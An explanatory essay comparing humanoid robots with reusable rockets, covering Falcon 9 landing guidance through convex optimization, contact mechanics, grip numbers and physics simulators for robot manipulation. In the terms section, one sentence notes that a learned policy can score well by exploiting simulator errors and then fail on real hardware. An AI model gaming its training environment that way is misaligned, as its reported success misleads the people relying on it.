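# General-purpose humanoid robots and reusable rockets: which is harder, and why

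## What is being compared, and what "harder" can mean

A reusable rocket is a launch vehicle that returns from flight, in whole or in part, fit to fly again. A general-purpose humanoid is a robot of roughly human shape that can do many kinds of physical work in places nobody has set up for it. SpaceX first landed the lower part of its Falcon 9 rocket in 2015 and has done so nearly 600 times since, according to Hackaday's *Launching Rockets Is Hard, Bring Them Back Is Harder*. Humanoids have no comparable record. They can dance, do backflips and run 100 metres faster than any person has, but in September 2026 the technology newsletter Understanding AI found that nearly every humanoid in commercial use was doing one narrow task, usually after a lot of setup and training.

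Many people conclude that the humanoid is harder. The usual explanation is that computers can predict a rocket landing but not what happens when a hand closes on an object, so reusable rockets needed only funding, while humanoids still need new ideas. Each part of that explanation could be true or false independently of the others. The answer may also depend on the rocket. Elon Musk, who runs both SpaceX and the company building the Optimus humanoid, ranks SpaceX's newer rocket, Starship, as harder than the robot. But Starship is meant to be fully reusable and Falcon 9 is only partly reusable, so his ranking may not apply to Falcon 9.

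### What comes back from a launch

A rocket bound for orbit is mostly propellant, and its tanks are dead weight once empty. Designers therefore build it in stages and drop each one when its propellant is spent. Falcon 9 has two stages. According to SpaceX's *Falcon 9*, the rocket is 70 metres tall and weighs about 549 tonnes. Nine engines drive the first stage, and one engine drives the second, which carries the payload on to orbit. Pneumatic pushers between the stages separate them.

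From then on the two stages fly separately. On one crewed mission, logged in NASA's *Falcon 9 Second Stage Engine Shuts Down*, the second stage reached orbit and shut down about nine minutes after liftoff, just before the first stage, or booster, was due to land in Florida. To return to land, the booster fires its engines to head back towards the coast, falls through the atmosphere while four fins steer it, and then relights for the powered descent, the last part of the landing, when engine thrust both slows and steers it. Lars Blackmore's *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* gives SpaceX's accuracy target as at least 99 percent of landings within 10 metres of the intended point on a ship and within 30 metres on land.

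Booster reuse means recovering and reflying only the first stage, as SpaceX does with Falcon 9, which gets a new second stage for every flight. Full reuse means recovering and reflying the upper stage too. This is a different problem because the upper stage returns at orbital speed, nearly 8 kilometres per second, and has to shed almost all of that energy as heat. It needs a shield that can survive this repeatedly without a tile-by-tile inspection. In The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025), a transcript, Musk said that nobody had ever made such a shield and that the Space Shuttle's had needed long repairs after every flight. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reported that a launch tower caught Starship's upper stage for the first time on 14 November 2026, though a caught stage still has to fly again before it counts as reused. A humanoid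 could easily turn out to be harder than booster reuse but easier than full reuse.

### What a factory arm does not have to do

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes. "Multipurpose" is fair because the same arm can weld one year and stack boxes the next, but somebody has to write the new program and arrange the new workplace around it.

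The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, describes the promise of humanoids, which he doesn't believe, as a machine that can step into existing manual jobs without anyone changing them. A human shape alone doesn't give a robot that ability. In its draft revision of the robotics vocabulary, ISO (2025) calls a robot humanoid if it has a body, head and limbs and looks and moves like a human, regardless of how many jobs it can do. Agility Robotics' Digit, which carries warehouse totes, meets that definition.

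Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) gives an example of a task that becomes harder in an unfamiliar workplace: writing on a whiteboard without crushing the tip of the marker. For more than 40 years, roboticists have known how to program an arm to do this by making it behave as if it were on a spring, soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. But to set the spring, they need to know a lot about the robot, the board and the task beforehand, and a humanoid in a stranger's kitchen has to manage without most of that knowledge. Even stairs and doors are still a problem. When the magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility whether the company's humanoid, Digit, could handle any set of stairs or any doorway, he answered, "Not reliably."

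Today's commercial robots fall somewhere between robot arms and the general-purpose humanoids that companies hope to build. Understanding AI describes a robot from the Chinese company Galbot that picks boxes off shelves in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took about 40 seconds per item, and Galbot had to train it for each new product, which the company says takes five minutes.

### Terms

A *degree of freedom* is one independent way in which a body or joint can move. A booster, treated as a rigid body, has six because it can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. For this reason, ISO limits the term to six in its draft and advises against using it for the motion of robots, though roboticists mostly ignore this advice. Musk counts 27 or 28 degrees of freedom in the human hand, and the objects it holds add more. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted by Brooks, points out that a towel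 can bunch up in any number of ways, while a wooden block can rest on one of only six sides.

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a robot senses into motor commands. It is now usually a neural network, and engineers often train it in a *simulator*, a program that takes the current state of the robot and its surroundings, plus a command, and computes the state a moment later. The policy can make enormous numbers of attempts there without breaking any hardware. But simulators contain errors, and a policy can score well by exploiting one of them, then fail on the real robot.

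The *sim-to-real gap* is the performance lost in that move. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, are careful to separate this loss from the mismatch between the simulated world and the real one. They write the loss as

$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $J$ is the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. A crude simulator doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. If the policy tolerates errors, it can transfer well anyway, and the survey's position is that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable in practice nor required.

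*Teleoperation* is control of a robot by a person at a distance. Companies use it to record examples for training, and sometimes to make a demonstration look better than the software is. Tesla appears to have done the latter when its Optimus robots served drinks at a 2024 event, according to Understanding AI. A *zero-shot* test puts a system in a place, or gives it objects, for which it had no specific training. The meaning of a zero-shot result depends on what exactly was new. In March 2026 the startup Generalist showed a robot putting a phone into its box at a trade show. The company had not trained the robot in that hall, but had spent a few days preparing the demonstration.

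### Four claims in one

The argument that humanoids are harder contains four claims that evidence can bear on:

1. Engineers can model a rocket landing well enough before the flight.
2. They cannot yet do the same for handling objects.
3. Batteries, motors and hands limit robots further, however good the software gets.
4. Rocket reuse waited on incentives, while humanoids wait on technical breakthroughs.

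The first two claims depend heavily on what "well enough" means. Nobody can forecast every gust, and Aljalbout and colleagues list atmospheric turbulence among the things simplified models cannot fully capture. Blackmore describes how winds push the booster off course on the way up and down, and how the engine burns and fins bring it back. So the model only has to be accurate enough for steering to correct the remaining error. Crashes caused by physics missing from the model would count against claim 1.

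Claim 2 concerns contact-rich manipulation, which means handling objects in ways that depend on touching, pressing, sliding or releasing them. Real materials deform under pressure, and two surfaces can go from sticking to slipping to separating. Simulators usually replace this with approximations that take less computation, such as contact at single points. The claim would be wrong if policies trained on these approximations worked on real objects anyway. Even if it is right, it could matter less than people think, because a robot can learn without a simulator. In September 2025 Holson published fifteen household challenges for robots, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. Within months, the startup Physical Intelligence had trained its robot on recordings of people teleoperating it and completed eleven of the challenges according to Scientific American's *He built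 the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, or ten according to Understanding AI.

The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, is evidence for claim 3. Understanding AI cites an analyst's figure of five to 15 minutes of work followed by 10 minutes of rest, because the robot overheats. But Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates it, which would suggest that the software is the problem. Teleoperation is a sensible test of the hardware, but an imperfect one. Teleoperators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so a task may fail because of the link to the operator rather than the robot's hand. A successful task also doesn't show whether the motors would last a shift.

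Claim 4 combines two claims, because a technical breakthrough is a method nobody yet has, whereas development is paying to refine a known method. Blackmore notes that a general solution for steering a lander to its target existed in one dimension from the 1960s, but that the three-dimensional version, worked out for Mars, came only in the decade before he wrote. Rocket landing therefore seems to have lacked a method as well as money. Experts disagree about what robots need. Most of those Quanta Magazine asked expected some new mix of hardware and software, and none thought it would take anything as exotic as artificial muscles. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the dominant AI design is "doomed to fail" and wants to start again from physics.

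### Five ways to be harder

Even if all four claims held, it would not settle which machine is harder, because the word has at least five meanings here.

One meaning of "harder" is that more of the physics is unknown. By that measure, the humanoid looks harder than the booster, because a working hand makes and breaks contact all day, while the booster touches a prepared surface once per flight. The humanoid is much closer in difficulty to full reuse, which also requires a heat shield.

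The humanoid also has to cope with a wider range of situations. A booster makes the same kind of landing every time, on a pad or ship that SpaceX has prepared for it. A household robot has to pick up a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water, which all respond differently to a grip. This measure tilts the comparison, however, because it sets a specialist against a generalist. Factory arms, which are specialized like boosters, were in use about half a century before reusable boosters.

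Rockets are harder when judged by the consequences of failure. Blackmore explains that Falcon 9 must reach zero speed at exactly zero altitude. If it stops too low it has already crashed, and if it stops too high it starts to climb again and can only cut its engines and fall. There is rarely propellant for a second try. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded in only 52 percent of its attempts at Holson's tasks, and roboticists were still impressed, since a botched sock does no harm. Harmless failures also make learning faster. The company trained the robot to turn a sock inside out on 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, and no rocket company can practise like that. Failure becomes more dangerous once a full-sized humanoid walks among people. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres away, and calculates that a robot twice as tall needs about eight times as much energy to stay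 balanced, energy that goes into its limbs if it falls.

Another measure of difficulty is time to first success. SpaceX had wanted a fully reusable orbital rocket since 2002 and took 13 years to land its first booster. Robots often reach a first success sooner. A computer-controlled arm at MIT was stacking blocks by 1961, and Holson had expected the hardest of his challenges to take a year or more.

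Robots fall behind rockets in the time they take to reach dependable service. The booster went from one landing to nearly 600 in about eleven years. Physical Intelligence's robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks, and Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail. He compared it with Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, which had cars on the road in 2009 but could not sell him a ride until 2024. Whether robots seem nearly finished or barely started therefore depends on whether they are judged by first successes or by dependable service.

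### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Theory can show that a computer will find the best landing path in time, or that a grasping problem has no such guarantee, but these results apply only to the problem as formulated. Measurements of batteries, motors and hands can show a particular machine's limits, but not whether the next model will share them. Controlled experiments come closest to testing claims 1 and 2, because researchers can change only the training while keeping the robot and task fixed, but they tend to cover a few tasks in one laboratory.

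Service records cover what happens outside the laboratory, but they need careful reading because companies pick the jobs, and a high success rate may reflect an easy one. Industrial history can show whether the money or the method came first, which claim 4 depends on, but each industry has only one history, so we can't see how it would have gone with a different budget. Forecasts are the weakest evidence about the machines themselves, but they show what well-informed engineers expected and, once the dates have passed, how far to trust their predictions.

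## The theory of landing a rocket

The claim that engineers can model a rocket landing well enough before the flight rests on a strong mathematical result. In the 2000s, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) formulated the landing problem so that a computer is guaranteed to find the path that burns the least propellant, or show that no path exists, within a number of steps known in advance. But they proved this for a simplified model of a Mars lander. The proof doesn't cover a booster descending through Earth's atmosphere, so it supports the claim less directly than people often suppose.

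### The equations of powered descent

Two equations describe how the lander moves. Leaving out the planet's rotation, which Carson, Açıkmeşe and Blackmore, in *Lossless Convexification of Powered-Descent Guidance with Non-Convex Thrust Bound and Pointing Constraints*, include, they are:

$$\ddot{\mathbf r} = \mathbf g + \frac{\mathbf T}{m}, \qquad \dot m = -\alpha \lVert \mathbf T\rVert$$

Here $\mathbf r$ is the lander's position, $\mathbf g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\mathbf T$ is the thrust (a vector, since the engine can point in different directions) and $m$ is the mass. The lander's acceleration equals $\mathbf g$ plus thrust divided by mass. Its mass falls at a rate proportional to the size of the thrust, with a constant $\alpha$ that depends on the engine. For a Mars lander with $\alpha = 4.53 \times 10^{-4}$ seconds per metre, producing 10,000 newtons of thrust burns about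 4.5 kilograms of propellant a second.

The lander starts at some position and velocity and has to come to rest at the target before its propellant runs out. It also has to stay inside a cone that opens upwards from the landing point, so that its path never skims the terrain or runs underground. The task is to choose the length of the flight, and the thrust at every moment, to burn as little propellant as possible.

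Nobody can do this calculation before launch because, as Sprague's *Onboard decision-making record* explains, it is nearly impossible to predict the rocket's exact position, speed and orientation when the landing burn has to begin. The flight computer must find the path on the way down, and according to Blackmore, it has a fraction of a second to do so. The rocket crashes if the computer finds no path in that time, and it may run out of propellant and crash if the path is poor.

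### Why a minimum throttle is a problem

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of a ball but not a ring. A convex problem asks for the lowest value of a bowl-shaped function over a convex set, and any answer that is the best among those near it is also the best overall. According to *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues, 2021), the solver finds the best answer if any answer exists, and otherwise returns proof that none does. It also needs no good first guess, and the amount of arithmetic has a known limit. General non-convex solvers offer none of these guarantees.

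Powered descent is not convex as it stands, partly because of how rocket engines work. At low thrust, combustion becomes unstable, so an engine that is running has a minimum thrust $\rho_1$ as well as a maximum $\rho_2$:

$$0 < \rho_1 \le \lVert \mathbf T\rVert \le \rho_2$$

The allowed thrusts therefore form a ball with a hollow centre. If the minimum thrust is 4,972 newtons, the engine can push with 5,000 newtons to the left or right, but it can't produce the point halfway between these, which is zero thrust. The term $\mathbf T/m$ is a separate difficulty because it divides one unknown by another, and a convex problem only allows equations that are linear in the unknowns.

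Guidance can take a shortcut by ignoring the limits and checking them afterwards, but this shrinks the region from which a lander can reach its target by a factor of ten or more, according to Blackmore, Açikmeşe and Scharf in *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization*.

### Lossless convexification

The JPL method, which Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen published in 2007, replaces the problem with an easier, convex one that they proved has the same answer. Engineers call this lossless convexification.

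The first step adds a new unknown, $\Gamma$, called a slack variable, to stand in for the size of the thrust:

$$\lVert \mathbf T\rVert \le \Gamma, \qquad \rho_1 \le \Gamma \le \rho_2, \qquad \dot m = -\alpha\,\Gamma$$

The minimum now applies to $\Gamma$ and not to the thrust itself. For thrust in a plane, the allowed combinations of $\mathbf T$ and $\Gamma$ fill a solid cone with its tip cut off, which is a convex set. But the set also includes combinations that no real engine could produce, such as zero thrust with $\Gamma$ at its minimum. The lander burns propellant according to $\Gamma$, so any thrust smaller than $\Gamma$ wastes propellant, which discourages these combinations.

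The second step deals with the division by mass. It replaces the old unknowns with thrust per unit mass, slack per unit mass and the logarithm of mass:

$$\mathbf u = \frac{\mathbf T}{m}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\Gamma}{m}, \qquad z = \ln m$$

The equations of motion become

$$\ddot{\mathbf r} = \mathbf g + \mathbf u, \qquad \dot z = -\alpha\,\sigma$$

and both are linear. The difficulty moves into the thrust limits, which now depend on mass:

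$$\rho_1 e^{-z} \le \sigma \le \rho_2 e^{-z}$$

*Powered Descent Guidance via First-Order Optimization with Expansive Projection* (2023) points out that the lower limit here is still convex but the upper one is not. Blackmore and colleagues replace the upper limit with a straight line and the lower with a parabola, both fitted around the mass the lander would have if it had flown at full thrust from the start. The real lander is never lighter than that, so any plan that meets the approximate limits also meets the true ones. The approximation slightly reduces the lander's range, so the whole procedure is not perfectly lossless, but the error is generally very small and has a known bound.

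The third step is to prove that the best plan never makes use of the extra freedom from the first. The proof uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that every optimal plan has to satisfy. It requires the thrust at each moment to make a certain expression as large as possible, and the part of the expression that contains the direction of the thrust is

$$\frac{\boldsymbol\lambda(t)\cdot \mathbf T}{m}$$

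The vector $\boldsymbol\lambda$ measures how much a small change in velocity at that moment would improve the rest of the flight. The model has constant gravity and no air, so $\boldsymbol\lambda$ changes linearly with time. It cannot be zero throughout, because that would violate the principle, so it is zero at one instant at most. At every other instant, the expression is largest when the thrust points along $\boldsymbol\lambda$ and is as large as $\Gamma$ permits. So $\lVert\mathbf T\rVert = \Gamma$, and since $\Gamma$ is at least the minimum thrust, $\lVert\mathbf T\rVert$ is as well.

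The relaxed problem allows every plan the real lander could follow, so its best plan burns no more propellant than the best real one. That plan also obeys the real limits, so it is the best real plan. The same reasoning shows that the engine should run at either its minimum or maximum thrust at almost every moment and switch between them.

The method is proven to work only for paths that touch the edge of the landing cone at most once before touchdown. The 2007 proof did not cover paths that touch the edge, and Blackmore and colleagues corrected this in 2010. Every Mars trajectory they had generated met the condition, and the thrust limits still held in artificial cases that broke it. Carson and colleagues later extended the method to limit how far the lander can tilt, so that its cameras keep the ground in view. In their example, a 45-degree limit raised propellant use from 200 to 222 kilograms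 and added almost 13 seconds to the flight.

### What the onboard computer solves

The method divides the flight into short steps and sets the thrust at each one, because a computer can't calculate it for infinitely many moments. The result is a *second-order cone program*, a standard type of convex problem with linear equations and limits on the lengths of vectors. Solving it doesn't determine the flight time, so the computer solves it repeatedly with different flight times, narrowing the range as it goes.

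Blackmore and colleagues tested this on a simulated 1,905-kilogram Mars lander carrying 400 kilograms of propellant, which began 1,500 metres up and about 2 kilometres to the side of its target. The program found a 78-second path that used 399.4 kilograms. When they gave the lander an extra 40 metres per second of sideways velocity, reaching the target would have taken at least 414 kilograms, so the program found the safe landing point closest to the target, 404 metres away. A method without the guarantee could easily have missed the first path, which left only 0.6 kilograms of propellant, or kept searching for a path to the target in the second case.

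Each of these calculations took more than 14 seconds on a MacBook Pro, far too long for a rocket already falling. Solvers have since become much faster. Sprague reports that a University of Washington team solved the problem in under one second on the flight computer of NASA's SPLICE landing programme, using a model of the lander's rotation as well as its position. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Submillisecond Sequential Convex Optimization for Powered Landing via Dynamics Condensation and xPIPG*, cut the typical time to 0.374 milliseconds for a lander with changing mass and air drag but no rotation. The same team's *Microsecond-Class Powered-Descent Optimization via Exact Condensation and Strong Convex Regularization* reduced it to 68 microseconds by also holding the mass constant and removing the minimum-thrust limit.

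Both 2026 results come from an ordinary PC processor, while spacecraft often use older chips hardened against radiation. The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a processor design about 20 years old. An earlier solver for landing through an atmosphere took about 0.6 seconds on a radiation-hardened processor. That is fast enough to plan a landing burn lasting tens of seconds, though it leaves less time for replanning.

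### A landing burn in numbers

A simple example shows how accurate the model has to be. Suppose a booster is falling straight down at 200 metres per second, and its engine produces a thrust of twice its weight. Ignore drag and the loss of mass. Half the thrust cancels gravity and the other half slows the booster at 9.81 metres per second squared, so the distance it needs to stop is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{200^2}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 2{,}039 \text{ metres}$$

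and the burn lasts about 20 seconds.

If the engine lights a tenth of a second late, the booster has fallen another 20 metres and picked up about 1 metre per second, which adds a further 20 metres to its stopping distance. Without a correction, it needs 40 metres more than it has to stop, and it hits the ground at about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres per hour. If the engine lights a tenth of a second early, the booster stops 40 metres up and begins to climb.

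An engine 1 percent weaker than expected is as damaging as late ignition, so a booster that followed a fixed plan would crash even if its model were 99 percent accurate.

The correction is small, however. To stop in the distance that remains after the late start, the booster has to slow at 10.0 metres per second squared instead of 9.81, which takes about 1 percent more thrust. The computer only needs to measure height and speed and solve the problem again, regardless of why the booster is low.

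The longer the computer waits to make a correction, the more extra thrust it needs. If it waits until the booster has slowed to 100 metres per second, 470 metres up, it needs about 4 percent more thrust. At 50 metres per second and 87 metres up, it needs 23 percent more. The engine must have that extra thrust available, but the plan that saves the most propellant runs it at a thrust limit nearly all the time. Carson and colleagues cap the planned thrust in their example at 80 percent of what the engine can produce, which leaves room for corrections.

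So in powered descent, small errors have small remedies, and a computer can work them out in time.

### From Mars theory to flight tests

JPL tried the method on real rockets before SpaceX landed a Falcon 9. It called the software G-FOLD (Guidance for Fuel Optimal Large Diverts). A divert is a sideways move to a different landing point. *Convex Optimization-based Trajectory Planning and Control* (Açıkmeşe, 2024) describes three flight campaigns between 2012 and 2014. In the first, the rocket followed paths that engineers had computed on the ground. In the other two, it computed its own paths in flight. It found its position using GPS in the second campaign and by comparing the terrain below with a map in the third.

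The rocket was Xombie, a small experimental vehicle from Masten Space Systems that took off and landed vertically, as the experimental DC-X had already done in the 1990s. According to NASA, Xombie began its flight on 20 September 2013 by moving diagonally away from its landing site, as a lander might in the worst case, and G-FOLD had to calculate in real time a return path that crossed over itself. A 2013 test included a divert of 800 metres.

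These flights showed that an onboard computer could calculate a landing trajectory and that a real rocket could follow it, but little about landing a booster from space, because Xombie made low-altitude hops and never went through re-entry.

It is also uncertain how much of the JPL method Falcon 9 uses. Blackmore, a co-author of the 2010 paper who later joined SpaceX, has written that the company uses the program CVXGEN to generate its flight code for onboard convex optimization, but he did not publish the equations. Malyuta and colleagues, including Açıkmeşe, only hypothesize that Falcon 9's landing software is closely related to lossless convexification.

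### What the equations leave out

The biggest omission from the Mars equations is air. Ignoring it is reasonable on Mars, but Earth's atmosphere is about 100 times as dense, which is why Blackmore calls landing on Earth "a very different problem." Drag depends on the square of the speed and on air density, which changes with height. Including it makes the equations nonlinear, so the straight-line argument in the proof no longer works.

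Engineers get around this with *sequential convex programming*. They guess a path, replace the curved parts of the problem with straight-line approximations near that path, solve the resulting convex problem, and repeat around the new path. Li and colleagues needed four rounds. Their solver passed all 100 tests with slightly different starting conditions. In a more accurate simulation of the main test case, the lander ended up 18 centimetres from the target.

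The problem of landing a booster on Earth is close enough to convex for repeated convex approximations to work. Wang (2024), in *A survey on convex optimization for guidance and control of vehicular systems*, notes that an answer found this way may be only locally optimal, and that checking whether it is the best is generally difficult. The common explanation that rocket landing is easy because it is convex is therefore too simple for these boosters.

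Wind adds error that can't be planned for in advance, and high-altitude winds regularly exceed 100 miles per hour. Blackmore explains that a ballistic missile arrives so fast that wind barely moves it, and an aeroplane can correct its course with its wings, but a booster landing vertically has neither the speed nor the wings. The landing burn is the last chance to remove the remaining error, so the rocket must move sideways while slowing down and still arrive upright and at rest. Blackmore counts this divert among the most challenging parts of the landing. He adds that a hardware failure may force the computer to replan several times on the way down.

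Some of the difficulties he describes have little to do with guidance. The booster decelerates at up to six times Earth's gravity on re-entry. Its legs have to absorb the landing and keep it from tipping over while adding as little mass as possible. Landing on Earth is easier than landing on Mars in one respect, because a booster can use GPS to find its position.

The equations also treat the engine as already running and the lander as a single point. But the engine has to relight while the booster falls tail-first through the air. The example above shows the effect of a tenth of a second's delay, and if the engine doesn't light at all, no guidance can help. The propellant left in nearly empty tanks can also slosh, which shifts the centre of mass and pushes the booster off balance. Engineers can model sloshing, and the control system that holds the booster upright has to compensate for it,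 but the convex problem leaves it out.

Landing also reduces the payload a rocket can carry. In the worked example, the engine has to supply 400 metres per second of velocity change, 200 to stop the booster and 200 to counter gravity during the burn. If the exhaust leaves at 2,800 metres per second, roughly right for a kerosene engine near the ground, the burn uses propellant equal to about 13 percent of the booster's mass at ignition. For a booster of 35 tonnes, Blackmore's figure for Falcon 9's first stage, that is nearly 5 tonnes of propellant that cannot help lift the payload. Legs, fins and propellant for the earlier burns add more mass. The payload shrinks by less than the added mass because the booster separates long before orbit.

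Recovery equipment reduces the payload more on an upper stage than on a booster. The upper stage goes all the way to orbit, so every kilogram of equipment on it takes a kilogram from the payload. At orbital speed, each kilogram also carries about 16 times the energy it would at 2 kilometres per second, a typical speed for a booster when the stages separate. Braking from orbital speed with the engine is impractical because, even with exhaust at 3,500 metres per second, it would take nearly nine kilograms of propellant for every kilogram of stage. The stage therefore has to brake against the air, behind a heat shield.

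Engineers have known since the 1960s how to build a heat shield that survives one reentry. The leading edge of Apollo's shield exceeded 2,500 degrees Celsius, and each capsule flew a single mission. The reusable shield that an upper stage needs is still an unsolved problem. A faster landing computer doesn't help, because the solution depends on how materials age over repeated flights, which engineers can learn only partly from models and ground tests.

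## The theory of gripping and moving objects

One set of equations describes a booster's motion from the start of its landing burn until its legs touch the ground, whereas the equations for a hand change every time a finger touches something, slips or lets go. The laws of contact are short and well tested, but they are hard to compute with because they switch abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another. This is good theoretical support for the claim that engineers cannot yet model the handling of objects well enough, but not proof, because a robot may be able to handle objects without accurate predictions.

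### Two laws of contact

Take two solid objects, such as a fingertip and a cup. Call the gap between them $\phi$ and the force with which they push each other apart $\lambda_N$. Then

$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_N \ge 0, \qquad \phi\,\lambda_N = 0$$

Two objects can't overlap, they can push but not pull on each other, and the gap and the force between them can't both be positive. For example, a cup one millimetre above a table gets no support from it. Mathematicians call this either-or rule complementarity.

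Coulomb's law covers friction, the sideways force $\boldsymbol\lambda_T$:

$$\lVert \boldsymbol\lambda_T \rVert \le \mu\,\lambda_N$$

The friction coefficient $\mu$ depends on both surfaces. The surfaces stick if the friction needed to prevent sliding is less than the limit. If they slide, friction equals the limit and opposes the motion.

A contact is always in one of three states: apart, sticking or sliding. The equations within each state are simple, but it is hard to know which state applies. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, point out that the state depends on how the contact point is about to move, which is what the simulator is trying to calculate. The simulator also can't determine the force from the gap between the surfaces, because when the gap is zero, the force could be any amount.

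The two laws together form a nonconvex problem that may not have a unique solution. For example, a four-legged robot standing still could divide the sideways forces among its feet in infinitely many ways. *Lyapunov stability of a rigid body with two frictional contacts* (2016) notes that the equations sometimes allow several motions, or none. A real object always behaves in one definite way, so in those cases the idealization must be wrong, probably because it treats the objects as perfectly rigid.

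### Counting the combinations

With three states per contact, ten contacts have up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. Geometry rules out most of them. A box resting on its four corners has 81 combinations by this count, but only 31 are possible, because one corner can't lift while the other three stay down, and if two corners stick, the other two can't slide.

In *Contact Mode Guided Motion Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021), Cheng, Huang and colleagues give $N^d$ as the growth rate of the number of contact combinations for one rigid object, where $N$ is the number of contacts and $d$ is the number of independent ways the object can still move. With many contacts, this is much slower than $3^N$. They usually found 50 to 400 combinations per object, even counting different sliding directions separately. *Passive Static Equilibrium with Frictional Contacts and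 Application to Grasp Stability Analysis* (2018) shows that the number of possible slip states of a grasped object also grows slowly, only with the square of the number of contacts.

A hand is worse because every finger joint adds another way to move. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh and colleagues, 2022) cites trillions of combinations for turning an object in a hand.

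A plan also has to put combinations in order. With 50 to choose from at each of five stages, there are more than 300 million sequences. Cheng and colleagues' planner avoids checking them all by growing a tree of positions the object can reach and trying the possible contact changes at each branch. In one of its fourteen test tasks, an object sat in a box with gaps too narrow for the robot's fingers. The planner's solution was to push on the top of the object to widen a gap, slide the object up the side and then grip it.

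The planner had to be given the object's shape, mass and friction, and it didn't allow the fingers to slide. Under those conditions, the 59,049 combinations are less of an obstacle than they seem, but an unfamiliar kitchen doesn't meet them.

### A pinch grip in numbers

Suppose a robot holds a 0.3-kilogram object between two fingertips, each pressing inwards with force $N$. The object weighs 2.94 newtons, and friction at each fingertip can support at most $\mu N$. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip needs

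$$N \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu} = \frac{0.3 \times 9.81}{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.9 \text{ newtons per finger}$$

A cautious engineer might add 20 percent to the grip force, for a squeeze of 3.5 newtons. The object then stays still as long as the true coefficient of friction is above about 0.42. If the surface is damp and the coefficient is only 0.3, the fingers can support only 2.1 newtons, and the object slides off a two-centimetre fingertip in about an eighth of a second. Lifting the object with an upward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared also uses up the whole margin, even if friction is as expected.

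Squeezing harder helps until the object breaks. If it crushes at 5 newtons, no pinch grip can hold it once the coefficient of friction drops below 0.29. Many robots also control the position of their fingers rather than the force. If a finger has a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, closing it one millimetre too far adds 5 newtons, enough to crush this object. Moving slowly makes such errors easier to avoid. According to Quanta Magazine, this is partly why Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, moves slowly when it grasps car parts but fluidly when it touches only the floor.

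A rocket with a weak engine also crashes if nothing corrects it, but sensors can detect early that the booster is too low, and a little more thrust fixes it. A drop in friction is much harder to detect before the object slips. While the object sticks, each fingertip carries half the weight, about 1.5 newtons, whether the coefficient of friction is 0.5 or 0.43, so a sensor that measures only the total force gives the same reading in both cases. Once the coefficient falls below 0.42, the object starts to fall. Real fingertips are soft and begin to slip at the edges, so a sensitive enough skin could detect the problem sooner, but the robot still has very little time to respond.

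### What simulators do instead

At each time step, often a few milliseconds long, a simulator finds which objects are touching, calculates the forces between them and updates their positions. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) traces the widely known simulators ODE, Bullet and PhysX to animation and games, where motion mainly had to look right. MuJoCo and Drake place more emphasis on physical accuracy for robotics.

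These methods all simplify the laws of contact to get an answer in time. Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt the main ones in one program and used each to simulate a cube sliding across a flat surface, a case simple enough that the correct answer is known.

| Simplification | Simulators | What it gives up | What happens to the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sided pyramid in place of the round cone of allowed friction forces | ODE, Bullet, DART, PhysX | Equal friction in every direction | It veers off a straight line |
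| Convex version of the contact problem | MuJoCo, Drake | The rule that there is no force across a gap | It bounces |
| RaiSim's own method | RaiSim | Friction that points directly against the motion | It loses too little energy |

The convex version invites comparison with rocket landing, where engineers also replaced a hard problem with a convex one but could prove that the best answer stayed the same. Here the answer changes whenever something slides. The two objects push on each other across a false gap of

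$$\Delta t\,\mu\,\lVert \mathbf v_T\rVert$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the time step and $\mathbf v_T$ is the sliding velocity. With a step of one millisecond, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and sliding at 10 centimetres per second, the gap is 0.05 millimetres. That hardly matters for a box, though it might for a key in a lock. With a step of 10 milliseconds and sliding at one metre per second, it is 5 millimetres.

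Simulators can keep the full laws. *Kamino* (2026) describes one that does, by including the correction for sliding that the convex version drops. This makes the problem nonconvex, and Le Lidec and colleagues found that the methods for solving it usually work but are not guaranteed to. They concluded that every existing approach gives up some accuracy, robustness or speed.

MuJoCo also softens contact, as if there were small springs between the surfaces, so that the contact forces have a unique solution. But Le Lidec and colleagues argue that the amount of softening has no physical basis, and they found that sideways softening makes contacts wobble when they should stick. *GS-Playground* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated arm gripped a cube, a ball or a bottle and shook it hard. With two of MuJoCo's settings, the arm kept hold in none of 90 trials, while with the GS-Playground developers'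 own simulator it kept hold in all 90. But the developers designed the test themselves, and it rewards holding on, which isn't the same as matching a real gripper.

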